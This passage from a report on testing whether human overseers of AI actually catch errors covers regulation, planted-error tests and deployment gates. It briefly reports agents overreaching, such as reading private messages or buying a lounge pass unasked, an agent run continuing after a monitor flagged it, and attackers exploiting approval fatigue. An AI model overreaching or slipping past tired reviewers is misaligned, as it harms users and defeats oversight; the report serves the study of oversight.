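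Article 14 sets a numerical requirement for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4%. If the same features misled both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check how closely their mistakes are related.

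Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is too little to compare operators' checking from one year to the next, so a deployer that wants to detect drift should keep them longer.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring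 system that went on the market in early 2027 without complying with either article, even if its staff checked the system less every year.

The same regulation weakened a related duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

### The draft European standard and Spain's forced-error test

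European standards should eventually make these duties more specific. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) explains this for a companion standard on logging.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and the public had until 7 October to comment. DIN lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the final standard could require more than awareness, but the testing clause takes up less than a page. Other clauses cover how quickly overseers have to react, what happens when they are overloaded, and systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

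The draft is also mainly for organisations that put AI on the market, according to DIN. A provider can test its system on a sample of users, but only a hospital can find out whether its own night-shift staff catch the system's errors.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

Until the European standard is ready, deployers could test their overseers with a method that AESIA recommends. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer then records how people respond, before the system's release and during training. In AESIA's example, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct dose.

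AESIA sets no pass mark, and it restricts forced errors to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This protects patients, but a doctor who catches nine of ten forced errors before the system is released may catch far fewer after six months of seeing few errors. Repeating the test later would help, as would adding invented patients to the doctor's normal queue.

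AESIA also recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the person finally did. These records, combined with an audit of which proposals were correct, would be enough to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance.

### British and Singaporean guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closer to asking for proof that human review is meaningful. UK law gives people additional safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation that says a person reviews its decisions may have to show that the review is more than a formality. The regulator's guidance suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading inputs and seeing whether they disagree.

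The guidance doesn't specify a catch rate or a number of tests. The number matters because a reviewer who catches only half of all errors would pass a single test half the time, but would pass five out of five only about 3% of the time.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI concentrates on where human approval is needed. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent has to stop and wait for a person. These should cover high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits that users set. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, but gives no figures for them.

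People stop reading approval requests when there are too many, so it is important to choose carefully which actions require approval. In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity described this approval fatigue as a core weakness of agents' safeguards. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries of dangerous actions.

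These companies have an interest in the argument because they sell agents, and an agent that interrupts less often is more convenient to use. But the lower refusal rate late in the sessions of Anthropic's testers, described earlier, gives the argument some support.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. This could make a busy operator's approvals worthless. An organisation that follows the advice should at least measure how often its operators catch errors at their actual workload, and require fewer approvals if the rate is poor.

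Guidance on AI agents also increasingly recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Such a policy needs audits to measure reliability, because if approvals were the only measure, errors that operators missed would count as evidence of reliability and lead to less checking.

### Assisted driving and nuclear control rooms

UN Regulation 171 covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it, including those in the EU, require manufacturers to meet it before selling such a system. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as where they are looking. If the driver looks away from the road for more than about five seconds, the car must warn them. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become stronger, and eventually the car must stop. The manufacturer must also monitor how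 safely the system performs after sales begin.

This is much closer to continuous measurement than anything in the AI Act. It covers every driver on every trip, and the car responds within seconds of a lapse.

But a driver who counts as engaged under the regulation can still miss a hazard. Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor, as they did in the Tesla study described earlier. Tesla's system checked for force on the wheel, and an inattentive driver can pass that check more easily than one that uses a camera to track gaze.

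The method would also transfer poorly to operators who review documents or code. Gaze is a useful warning sign in driving because a driver who looks away from the road can't see a hazard ahead, but an operator can look straight at a false citation and believe it. In the experiment with 36 programmers, eye tracking did little to separate catches from misses. A better equivalent might be a prompt that appears when an operator approves a contract without opening any of its attachments. OpenAI used a related idea in Operator, an early web-browsing agent, which required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

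The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, focuses on results. Before a new control room goes into operation, the company applying to run the plant tests it with trained crews in a realistic simulator, a step called integrated system validation. The scenarios include normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The company sets acceptance criteria in advance, such as whether the crew completes a critical action in the time available. If a crew fails to meet a criterion, the company has to find and resolve the cause before the design can pass.

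The guidance requires the company to state its success criteria before anyone knows the results. It doesn't set one success rate for every plant, because the right criteria depend on the design and the scenario. It also treats the crew, the procedures and the equipment as one system, so if operators miss an alarm, the designers can't simply blame them. The alarm may be badly placed or one of fifty sounding at once.

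Validation has limits that matter for AI too. Crews are expensive to assemble, so few are tested. If four crews each succeed in a scenario, the true success rate could still be as low as 47%. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so a good result shows what they can do when they are alert, but it doesn't show whether they would do the same after a year without a serious fault.

The nuclear industry partly addresses this with later checks. NUREG-0711 calls for a programme to monitor human performance after the plant opens, so that the company can tell whether its validation results still hold. Licensed reactor operators in the US also take an operating test every year. Organisations that use AI could copy this sequence, but they would also have to test again after each significant update, because an AI system may receive several in a year.

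### The US military's research on calibrated trust

The US Defense Department is one of the few official bodies to make calibrated trust an explicit goal. In 2023 it established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. CaTE conducts research and doesn't approve weapons. Its work supports a department strategy that calls for testing based on real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.

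*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the centre's work with 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop exercise with 13 soldiers to live-fire trials of an armed drone and a four-legged robot. The researchers thought existing trust questionnaires, including the Jian checklist and TOAST, were too general for combat, so they wrote their own. Soldiers used it to compare the AI with a human "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

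The questionnaire did not work as planned. The researchers analysed answers from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers, to see which questions measured the same thing. They found four groups. Three made sense, covering how well the device worked and followed the mission plan, how dangerous or negligent it seemed, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable questions about trust that ran opposite to what they expected. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

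Publishing this result was useful because a confusing questionnaire could otherwise have become the basis for fielding decisions. The result also suggests that writing a new questionnaire for each high-stakes field is harder than it looks. An organisation could instead ask for forecasts of the kind described earlier.

One of the live-fire trials came closer to testing calibration. Eighteen soldiers used the drone in three groups, and the researchers varied how successfully it performed for each group. If trust tracked reliability, it would have been highest in the group whose drone performed best. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report whether it was, because they were still analysing the data. The groups were also small, and the trial ended when all three drones had broken. In a virtual exercise with 26 soldiers, the researchers measured performance and reliance as well as trust, which could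 eventually show whether soldiers' answers about trust match their behaviour.

The centre has also produced a guidebook on system reliability and operators' trust for people who develop and test autonomous weapons. But none of the work with soldiers provides a minimum trust score for a weapon, and a questionnaire that doesn't clearly measure trust couldn't justify one.

### Agent Reliability Profiles in finance

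*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most official rules in treating human approval as something an organisation has to demonstrate. It proposes a standard document for each AI agent that a bank or insurer uses, stating how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The proposal is a working draft with no legal force. In April 2026, US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk, so American banks have no equivalent official standard.

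The autonomy scale runs from T0, where the AI can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval within fixed limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the AI handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

To claim T2, a bank needs both approval prompts and evidence that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If the logs consistently show reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. This has a similar effect to the UK rule on meaningful involvement, since neither counts approval without real review as human oversight.

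The evidence for T2 includes approval latency (how long reviewers take), edit and rejection rates, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether the screen shows the specific account or file that an action will affect. Hsu and colleagues add habituation tests, which is another name for planted errors.

The habituation tests are the most important part because the other figures depend on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer handles 200 actions a month. In about 82% of months, a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject, and so would have the same rejection rate as someone who approved everything without reading it. A bank that required a minimum rejection rate would encourage reviewers to reject good work.

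Each profile expires. In the two worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that ordinarily void a profile include a new setting, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, and a new model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

Hsu and colleagues' examples of material changes concern the agent, its owner and its controls, but not the reviewers' working conditions. If a bank doubled each reviewer's workload, careful reviewers could start approving reflexively even though the agent had not changed. The bank's claim to T2 would then be false, but the bank would discover this only by examining its logs or running another habituation test. It would be safer to treat large changes in staffing or workload as material too.

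The proposal also grades the evidence for each of a profile's four parts. Level 1 is the bank's own description, Level 2 is the bank's own testing, and Level 3 is testing by an independent assessor. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has tested everything except the autonomy claim, which is supported only by the bank's description, the overall level is 1. A bank therefore can't use strong evidence about its software to make up for weak evidence about its reviewers.

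Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds separating careful from reflexive approval still need validation in the field, and that it remains an open question whether habituation tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations. The link between planted-image scores and covert tests at airports is encouraging, but reviewing payments is a different job, and someone would have to make the same comparison there. Hsu and colleagues also call for worker protections, because an employer could misuse the results to punish reviewers.

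They also argue that an agent that acts without approval, but within tested limits and with a safe way to stop, may be less dangerous than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback. For example, a bank that finds its reviewers catch few errors could get more protection from capping payment size than from adding another round of approvals.

### Requiring oversight and requiring proof that it works

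The regimes differ most in what they accept as evidence:

| Regime | What has to be shown | By whom | When | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People can oversee the system, and the overseers have training and authority | Provider and deployer | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people for biometric matches, six months of logs |
| UK regulator's guidance | Human review is meaningful | Organisation making the decision | No fixed schedule | None |
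| Singapore's framework | Approval checkpoints exist and oversight still works | Organisation using the agent | Before and during use | None |
| UN Regulation 171 | The car detects and responds to inattention | Car manufacturer | Before sale, then on every trip | A warning after about five seconds |
| NUREG-0711 | Crews meet set criteria in the control room | Company applying to run the plant | Before operation, with monitoring afterwards | Criteria specific to each plant |
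| Agent Reliability Profile (proposal) | Approvals are substantive | Bank, or an independent assessor | Monthly in the examples, and after material changes | None yet |

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system, which makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases at each. Both appoint trained doctors to oversee it, teach them about automation bias and give them the power to override it. Doctors at the first hospital catch 90% of the errors and miss 20, while doctors at the second catch 10% and miss 180. A regulator could argue that the second hospital's oversight isn't effective even though it took the same measures as the first, but would need a catch rate to prove it. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require either hospital to measure one.

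Regulators have reasons to be cautious about demanding proof. A small clinic may not handle enough cases to estimate a catch rate well, and a badly chosen target could lead operators to reject good outputs or learn to recognise the tests. A single pass mark for every use would also make little sense, because missing an overdose is more serious than missing a spelling mistake. But regulators could require organisations to measure and report how many serious errors their operators catch, with the margin of error, without first agreeing on a universal pass mark. NUREG-0711 shows that a regulator can let each applicant set the criteria and still insist on seeing the test.

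## Setting and running a deployment gate

A deployment gate is a measurement with a pass mark that an organisation has to meet before it deploys an AI system, keeps it in use or gives it more autonomy. Gates for human checkers already exist outside AI. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, set one for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Each examiner takes a 10-slide test at least once a year and needs 90% to pass. Anyone who fails takes another within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory has to retrain the examiner and have all their new slides re-examined until they pass a 20-slide test. An examiner who fails that test has to stop work until they have completed at least 35 hours of training and passed another 20-slide test.

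The consequences are clear in advance, and re-examining the slides protects patients while an examiner's competence is in doubt. But ten slides are too few to judge an examiner. If every slide counted equally, an examiner who is right 80% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing, and one who is right 95% of the time would have a 9% chance of failing.

*Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) sets out other objections from professional bodies representing the people who took the test. Slides with the same official answer weren't equally hard. In one workshop, 67% of examinees gave the official answer for one slide, compared with 92% and 94% for two others in the same category. The test also didn't allow for the computer-assisted screening that many laboratories used, and it scored people individually, although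 they would normally consult a colleague when unsure. The professional bodies had an interest in weakening the test, but an AI gate could easily have the same faults.

### What a gate measurement needs

A gate measurement should be closely linked to harm, so a gate should count an error as caught only if the operator stops it before it could do damage. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A problem can be noticed long before it is stopped. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

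Someone other than the operator has to establish which outputs were wrong, as operator B's log showed. Many organisations may not do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation, possibly by the operators themselves.

The measurement also needs enough events. A modest test requires about 46, and an operator who encounters two of the AI's own errors a month would take almost two years to reach that number. The result also has to arrive while the organisation can still act on it, and it has to stay informative once people know that a launch depends on it. This rules out measuring anything an operator can improve without checking better, such as how long a document stays open on their screen.

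| Measurement | Linked to harm | Independent truth | Enough events | Time to a result | Hard to game | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Weakly | No | Yes | Days | No | Inquiry |
| Approval rate | Only alongside an audit | No | Yes | Immediate | No | Inquiry |
| Review time | Weakly | No | Yes | Immediate | No | Inquiry |
| Audited over-reliance | Directly | Yes | Only if the AI errs often | Weeks or months | Mostly | Can block |
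| Planted-error catch rate | Directly, if plants resemble real errors | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks | Partly | Can block |
| Recovery time after a failure | Weakly | Only alongside an audit | Rarely | Weeks or months | Partly | Inquiry |

Only audited over-reliance and the planted-error catch rate provide strong enough evidence to block deployment. They complement each other because audits find real errors, but few of them, while planting supplies many errors that may not be realistic.

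The other four should prompt someone to investigate. A sudden fall in review time might mean that operators have stopped reading, or that a new screen puts the evidence in one place. An approval rate above the AI's audited reliability shows that operators are approving some wrong outputs, but a matching rate isn't enough to justify a pass, as operator B also showed.

### Deriving the pass mark

The pass mark depends on how many undetected failures are tolerable. Suppose the organisation decides that it can accept at most 1 serious undetected failure per 1,000 cases. At 20,000 cases a year, that is 20 people harmed, so those who might be among them should have a say in the figure. Suppose also that an audit has put the upper limit on the AI's rate of serious errors at 1%. Since the residual failure rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that operators miss:

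- 1% × (1 − catch rate) ≤ 0.1%
- catch rate ≥ 90%

Operators who catch 90% of planted errors in a small test haven't shown that their true catch rate is 90%, because they may have been lucky. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter rule for approving AI agents for business use, which requires the lower confidence limit, and not just the estimate, to reach the target. Under the same rule, operators pass only if a team with a true catch rate below 90% would do as well as they did less than 5% of the time. If no misses are allowed, the test needs 29 planted errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. It needs 46 if one miss is allowed and 61 if two are.

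| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true catch rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 88% |

Teams that are too weak rarely pass these tests, but teams that are good enough often fail them. A team that catches 95% of errors would fail even the longest test more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, that team would need a test with about 180 planted errors and up to 11 misses allowed. Failing a short test therefore shows only that the organisation hasn't yet demonstrated that its operators catch more than 90% of errors, not that they catch fewer. The testers of Claude Code who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands would have failed any of these tests.

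The numbers in the table assume that each planted error is a separate piece of evidence. Ten planted errors reviewed by one operator are worth less than ten reviewed by different people, because a careful operator will tend to catch them all and a careless one will miss several. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity on a scale from 0, where errors reviewed by the same operator are no more alike than any others, to 1, where one result per operator reveals everything. If each operator gets m planted errors and the correlation is ρ, the organisation has to multiply the number of planted errors by:

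- 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten planted errors per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the test needs about 129 planted errors instead of 46. That would take thirteen operators. At one planted error per 100 outputs, each would review 1,000 outputs, or about two weeks' work for someone who handles 2,000 a month. If the allowed proportion of misses stays the same, the whole team could miss two. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the organisation should replace it with an estimate from its own results. If the correlation were 0.5, the test would need about 253 planted errors.

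As with any test that uses planted errors, the organisation also needs to limit how many correct outputs operators reject.

### What planting saves, and what it assumes

An organisation could skip planting errors and audit the final results directly, but it would need about 3,000 random cases with no undetected failures to show that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 1,000. With planting, it needs about 300 random outputs with no errors, to show that the AI's error rate is below 1%, and 29 planted errors with no misses. Planting takes about a tenth of the work, but the result depends on assumptions that a direct audit doesn't need.

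The most important assumption is that operators catch planted errors as often as real ones. The choice of errors can largely determine the score, as with the programmers' refund and scheduling defects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were 2 points out, 41% of those 3 points out and 55% of those 4 points out.

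A set of planted errors can also leave out a whole type of failure. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have different blind spots from AI reviewers, but an omission gives any reader less to notice. A set that contained only false statements would not test whether operators notice a missing warning.

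Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that can test this assumption:

- ratio = share of the AI's own errors missed / share of planted errors missed

A ratio of 1 means that planted errors are as hard to catch as the AI's own. The team in the earlier example caught 85% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, so it missed 15% and 40%, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. If the ratio stayed the same, the pass mark for planted errors would have to rise from 90% to about 96%, and a test with no misses would need 79 planted errors instead of 29. Estimating the ratio well takes many natural errors, which a new system won't have produced yet. Until then, the organisation should choose a cautious ratio, such as 2, and correct it as audits find more natural errors.

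The AI's error rate and the operators' catch rate also have to cover the same kinds of case and the same severity. Combining an error rate for all cases with a catch rate for easy ones would give a meaningless result. The operators' workload and the frequency of planted errors should match conditions after the test, because people catch more errors when errors are common.

When a result depends on two 95% limits, the overall confidence may be as low as 90%, because either limit could be wrong. Using 97.5% limits for both keeps the overall confidence at 95% or higher, but raises the shortest test from 29 planted errors to 36.

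### Testing the whole chain

Operators often see only the outputs that software sends them. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50. An organisation that planted errors only among the cases that reach reviewers would miss every failure earlier in the process. For example, if a monitor sends reviewers 80% of dangerous actions and they stop 95% of those, the reviewers score 95% but the whole process stops only 76%.

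Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They work for Apollo Research, which tests AI monitors for companies, so they might favour more testing anyway. But they report that nobody has published such a test of the reviewers, who are the last chance to stop what the monitors miss.

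Chatrath and colleagues at the data company Scale AI calculate how accurate reviewers need to be when nobody has measured their accuracy. Suppose an AI handles 70% of cases alone and gets 99% of those right, and the organisation needs 97% of all cases to end correctly. Reviewers then have to resolve at least 92% of the remaining cases correctly. The organisation can test reviewers against this break-even figure instead of assuming they are accurate enough.

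If its operators fail the test, an organisation may want to replace case-by-case approval with something less tiring, such as rules that users write in advance. The replacement needs the same test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an AI assistant. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

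One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI review first | Rules written in advance |
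|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, but that estimate is less precise because only 16 of them had written rules. The rules group blocked less overreach in both analyses, so the late recruits are unlikely to explain the difference.

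The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Yan's data can't show why they approved more than the other groups did. Perhaps writing rules had already made them feel protected.

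Some of this overreach may have been welcome. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 32% for people who approved every action and 61% for those who wrote rules. The session took about 11 minutes and no real money or data was at stake, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to people using their own accounts.

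An organisation that relied on weaker measurements would have missed the problem. The rules cut the number of prompts by 39%, the assistant still completed nearly all the necessary actions, and participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. The AI reviewer would also have passed if tested alone, because it referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, but participants then approved almost half of them.

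### When to test

A test before launch shows whether operators can catch the AI's errors under good conditions, when they are new to the system, probably expect a test, and haven't yet seen months of correct outputs. Operators who fail at this point are unlikely to do better later, so the launch should wait. A pass should be provisional and lead only to a limited rollout, with another test once the work has become routine.

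The organisation needs to know how operators handle the first error after a long error-free run. Each operator can encounter only one such error per run, so the test takes more people but fewer planted errors. With one error per operator, the multiplier for similar results falls to 1, and 29 operators who all catch theirs would be enough. A smaller team would have to collect results over several runs and allow for testing the same people more than once.

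Giving an AI more autonomy usually means that people check less of its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". With no human check, the AI's own error rate has to be below 1 in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 audited cases without an error, instead of 300. If operators will supervise the agent without approving each action, their old catch rate won't apply, so they need to be tested under the new arrangement.

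Ghanem would base an agent's autonomy partly on whether an action can be undone. An agent might block a suspicious internet address without approval if the block expires automatically, but a person would still have to approve a change to the code that controls logins. People would always decide whether to widen these limits.

After an update, both halves of the calculation may be out of date, because the new version may make more errors or different ones. The organisation should keep the old version running, or restrict the new one, until it has audited a sample of the new version's output and tested operators with planted errors of the new kinds. This gets expensive when the provider updates the system every few weeks. A customer that can't afford to retest so often should ask for a fixed version, or rely on protections that don't depend on how well operators know the system.

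The test after a failure should include errors like the one that got through. Operators will probably be more alert than usual just after the failure, so a good result in the first week is weak evidence of how they will work later. The organisation could resume limited use after one passed test, but should restore full use only after a second, two or three months later.

### Who runs the test and what follows a fail

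The team that wants to launch the system shouldn't choose the planted errors, mark the results or decide what counts as a catch. A separate safety or audit department can do these jobs for most systems. For the most dangerous ones, Pistillo and colleagues recommend independent examiners, government assessors or both. Examiners also need real access. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment of a frontier AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and one planned check was dropped midway.

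The organisation should write down the pass mark, the number of planted errors and the consequences of failing before anyone sees a result. It should also limit retests, because a team that catches exactly 90% of errors has about a 5% chance of passing any one test but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh cases whenever an organisation changes its oversight arrangements after seeing the results. The organisation should also keep failed results and include them in any later claim about how well the check works.

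The remedy should depend on why operators missed errors. If they caught most errors on quiet days but few on busy ones, a slower rollout would give them more time per case. If they missed the same kind of error whatever their workload, the system probably needs a redesign, such as showing the source beside each claim. Retraining operators makes sense only when some catch errors that others with the same evidence and time miss.

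If neither change works, the organisation should not rely on the human check in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators can keep reviewing outputs, but the organisation should assume in its calculation that they catch nothing. In the example, the rate of undetected failures could then be as high as 10 per 1,000, ten times the tolerable rate. The organisation would have to make the AI ten times as reliable, add another protection or not deploy it.

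Safety engineers at chemical plants and refineries make similar decisions when they work out how much each protection reduces the risk of an accident. A 90% catch rate reduces the risk tenfold. According to a presentation by the UK HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the international standard IEC 61511 limits the credit for a plant's basic control system, which includes the operators' actions, to less than a tenfold reduction. Companies differ over how much credit to give operators who respond to alarms. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give none, while others allow up to a hundredfold reduction. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that the operator has a 90% chance of success. A 90% pass mark for AI operators is therefore demanding,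 even by the standards of an industry with much more experience of supervising machines.

Operators who fail the gate can still receive partial credit for catching errors. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects the evidence for a claim about human action to be in proportion to the risk reduction claimed. Suppose operators catch 80 of 100 planted errors. They fail the gate, but their true catch rate is probably at least 72%, ignoring any similarity between results from the same operator. The organisation could claim a 72% catch rate if it also showed that the AI's error rate was below about 0.36%, since the rate of uncaught errors would then be below 28% of 0.36%, or about 1 in 1,000.

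Safety cases for advanced AI can also claim more for human oversight than they have shown. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an objection from reviewers that the Google DeepMind safety case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do. The reviewers added that an AI might produce more work than people could realistically check. A catch rate measured at a realistic workload would answer much of this objection.

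### Teaching to the test

Operators may learn to catch only the gate's planted errors, and this risk is serious if the same errors return each year or have a recognisable style. Practice on planted errors is still useful when they resemble real ones. For example, an operator who has learned to look up every citation because some are planted fakes will also catch fake citations that nobody planted.

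Ghanem's ratio can help distinguish better checking from familiarity with the test. Suppose operators' miss rate on planted errors falls from 20% to 5% in a year. If their miss rate on the AI's own errors falls by a similar proportion, they have become better at checking. If that rate stays at 20%, the ratio has risen from 1 to 4, and they have probably learned to recognise the planted errors. The organisation should then replace the planted errors and stop relying on the recent scores.

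Managers can also game a gate by scheduling the test for a quiet week or choosing their best operators, so the people who run the gate should pick the shifts and operators at random.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Another objection is that a gate can't cover the failures that matter most. Showing that an AI causes a disaster less than once in a million cases would take about three million audited cases without one, and no organisation can wait for a disaster to measure how its operators respond. The objection is right that a gate can't establish the AI's error rate for such failures, and without that rate nobody can calculate how often a disaster would get past both the AI and the operator.

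Planted failures can still test how operators would respond to events that are too rare to observe. Airports test screeners with images of bombs, although almost none of them will ever see a real one. An organisation can similarly test whether operators would stop an agent from deleting a database, even if no agent has tried. If operators do poorly, that is a good reason to block deployment, however rare the real event. A good result is a much weaker reason to approve deployment, because the test covers only disasters that somebody thought to plant.

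A 90% catch rate is too low for a failure that would be unacceptable even once, since it lets one attempt in ten through. The organisation shouldn't rely on operators to stop such failures. It can instead remove the agent's ability to cause them, for example by keeping backups the agent can't reach or capping the payments it can make. A bank can set such a cap without knowing how often the agent would try to exceed it.
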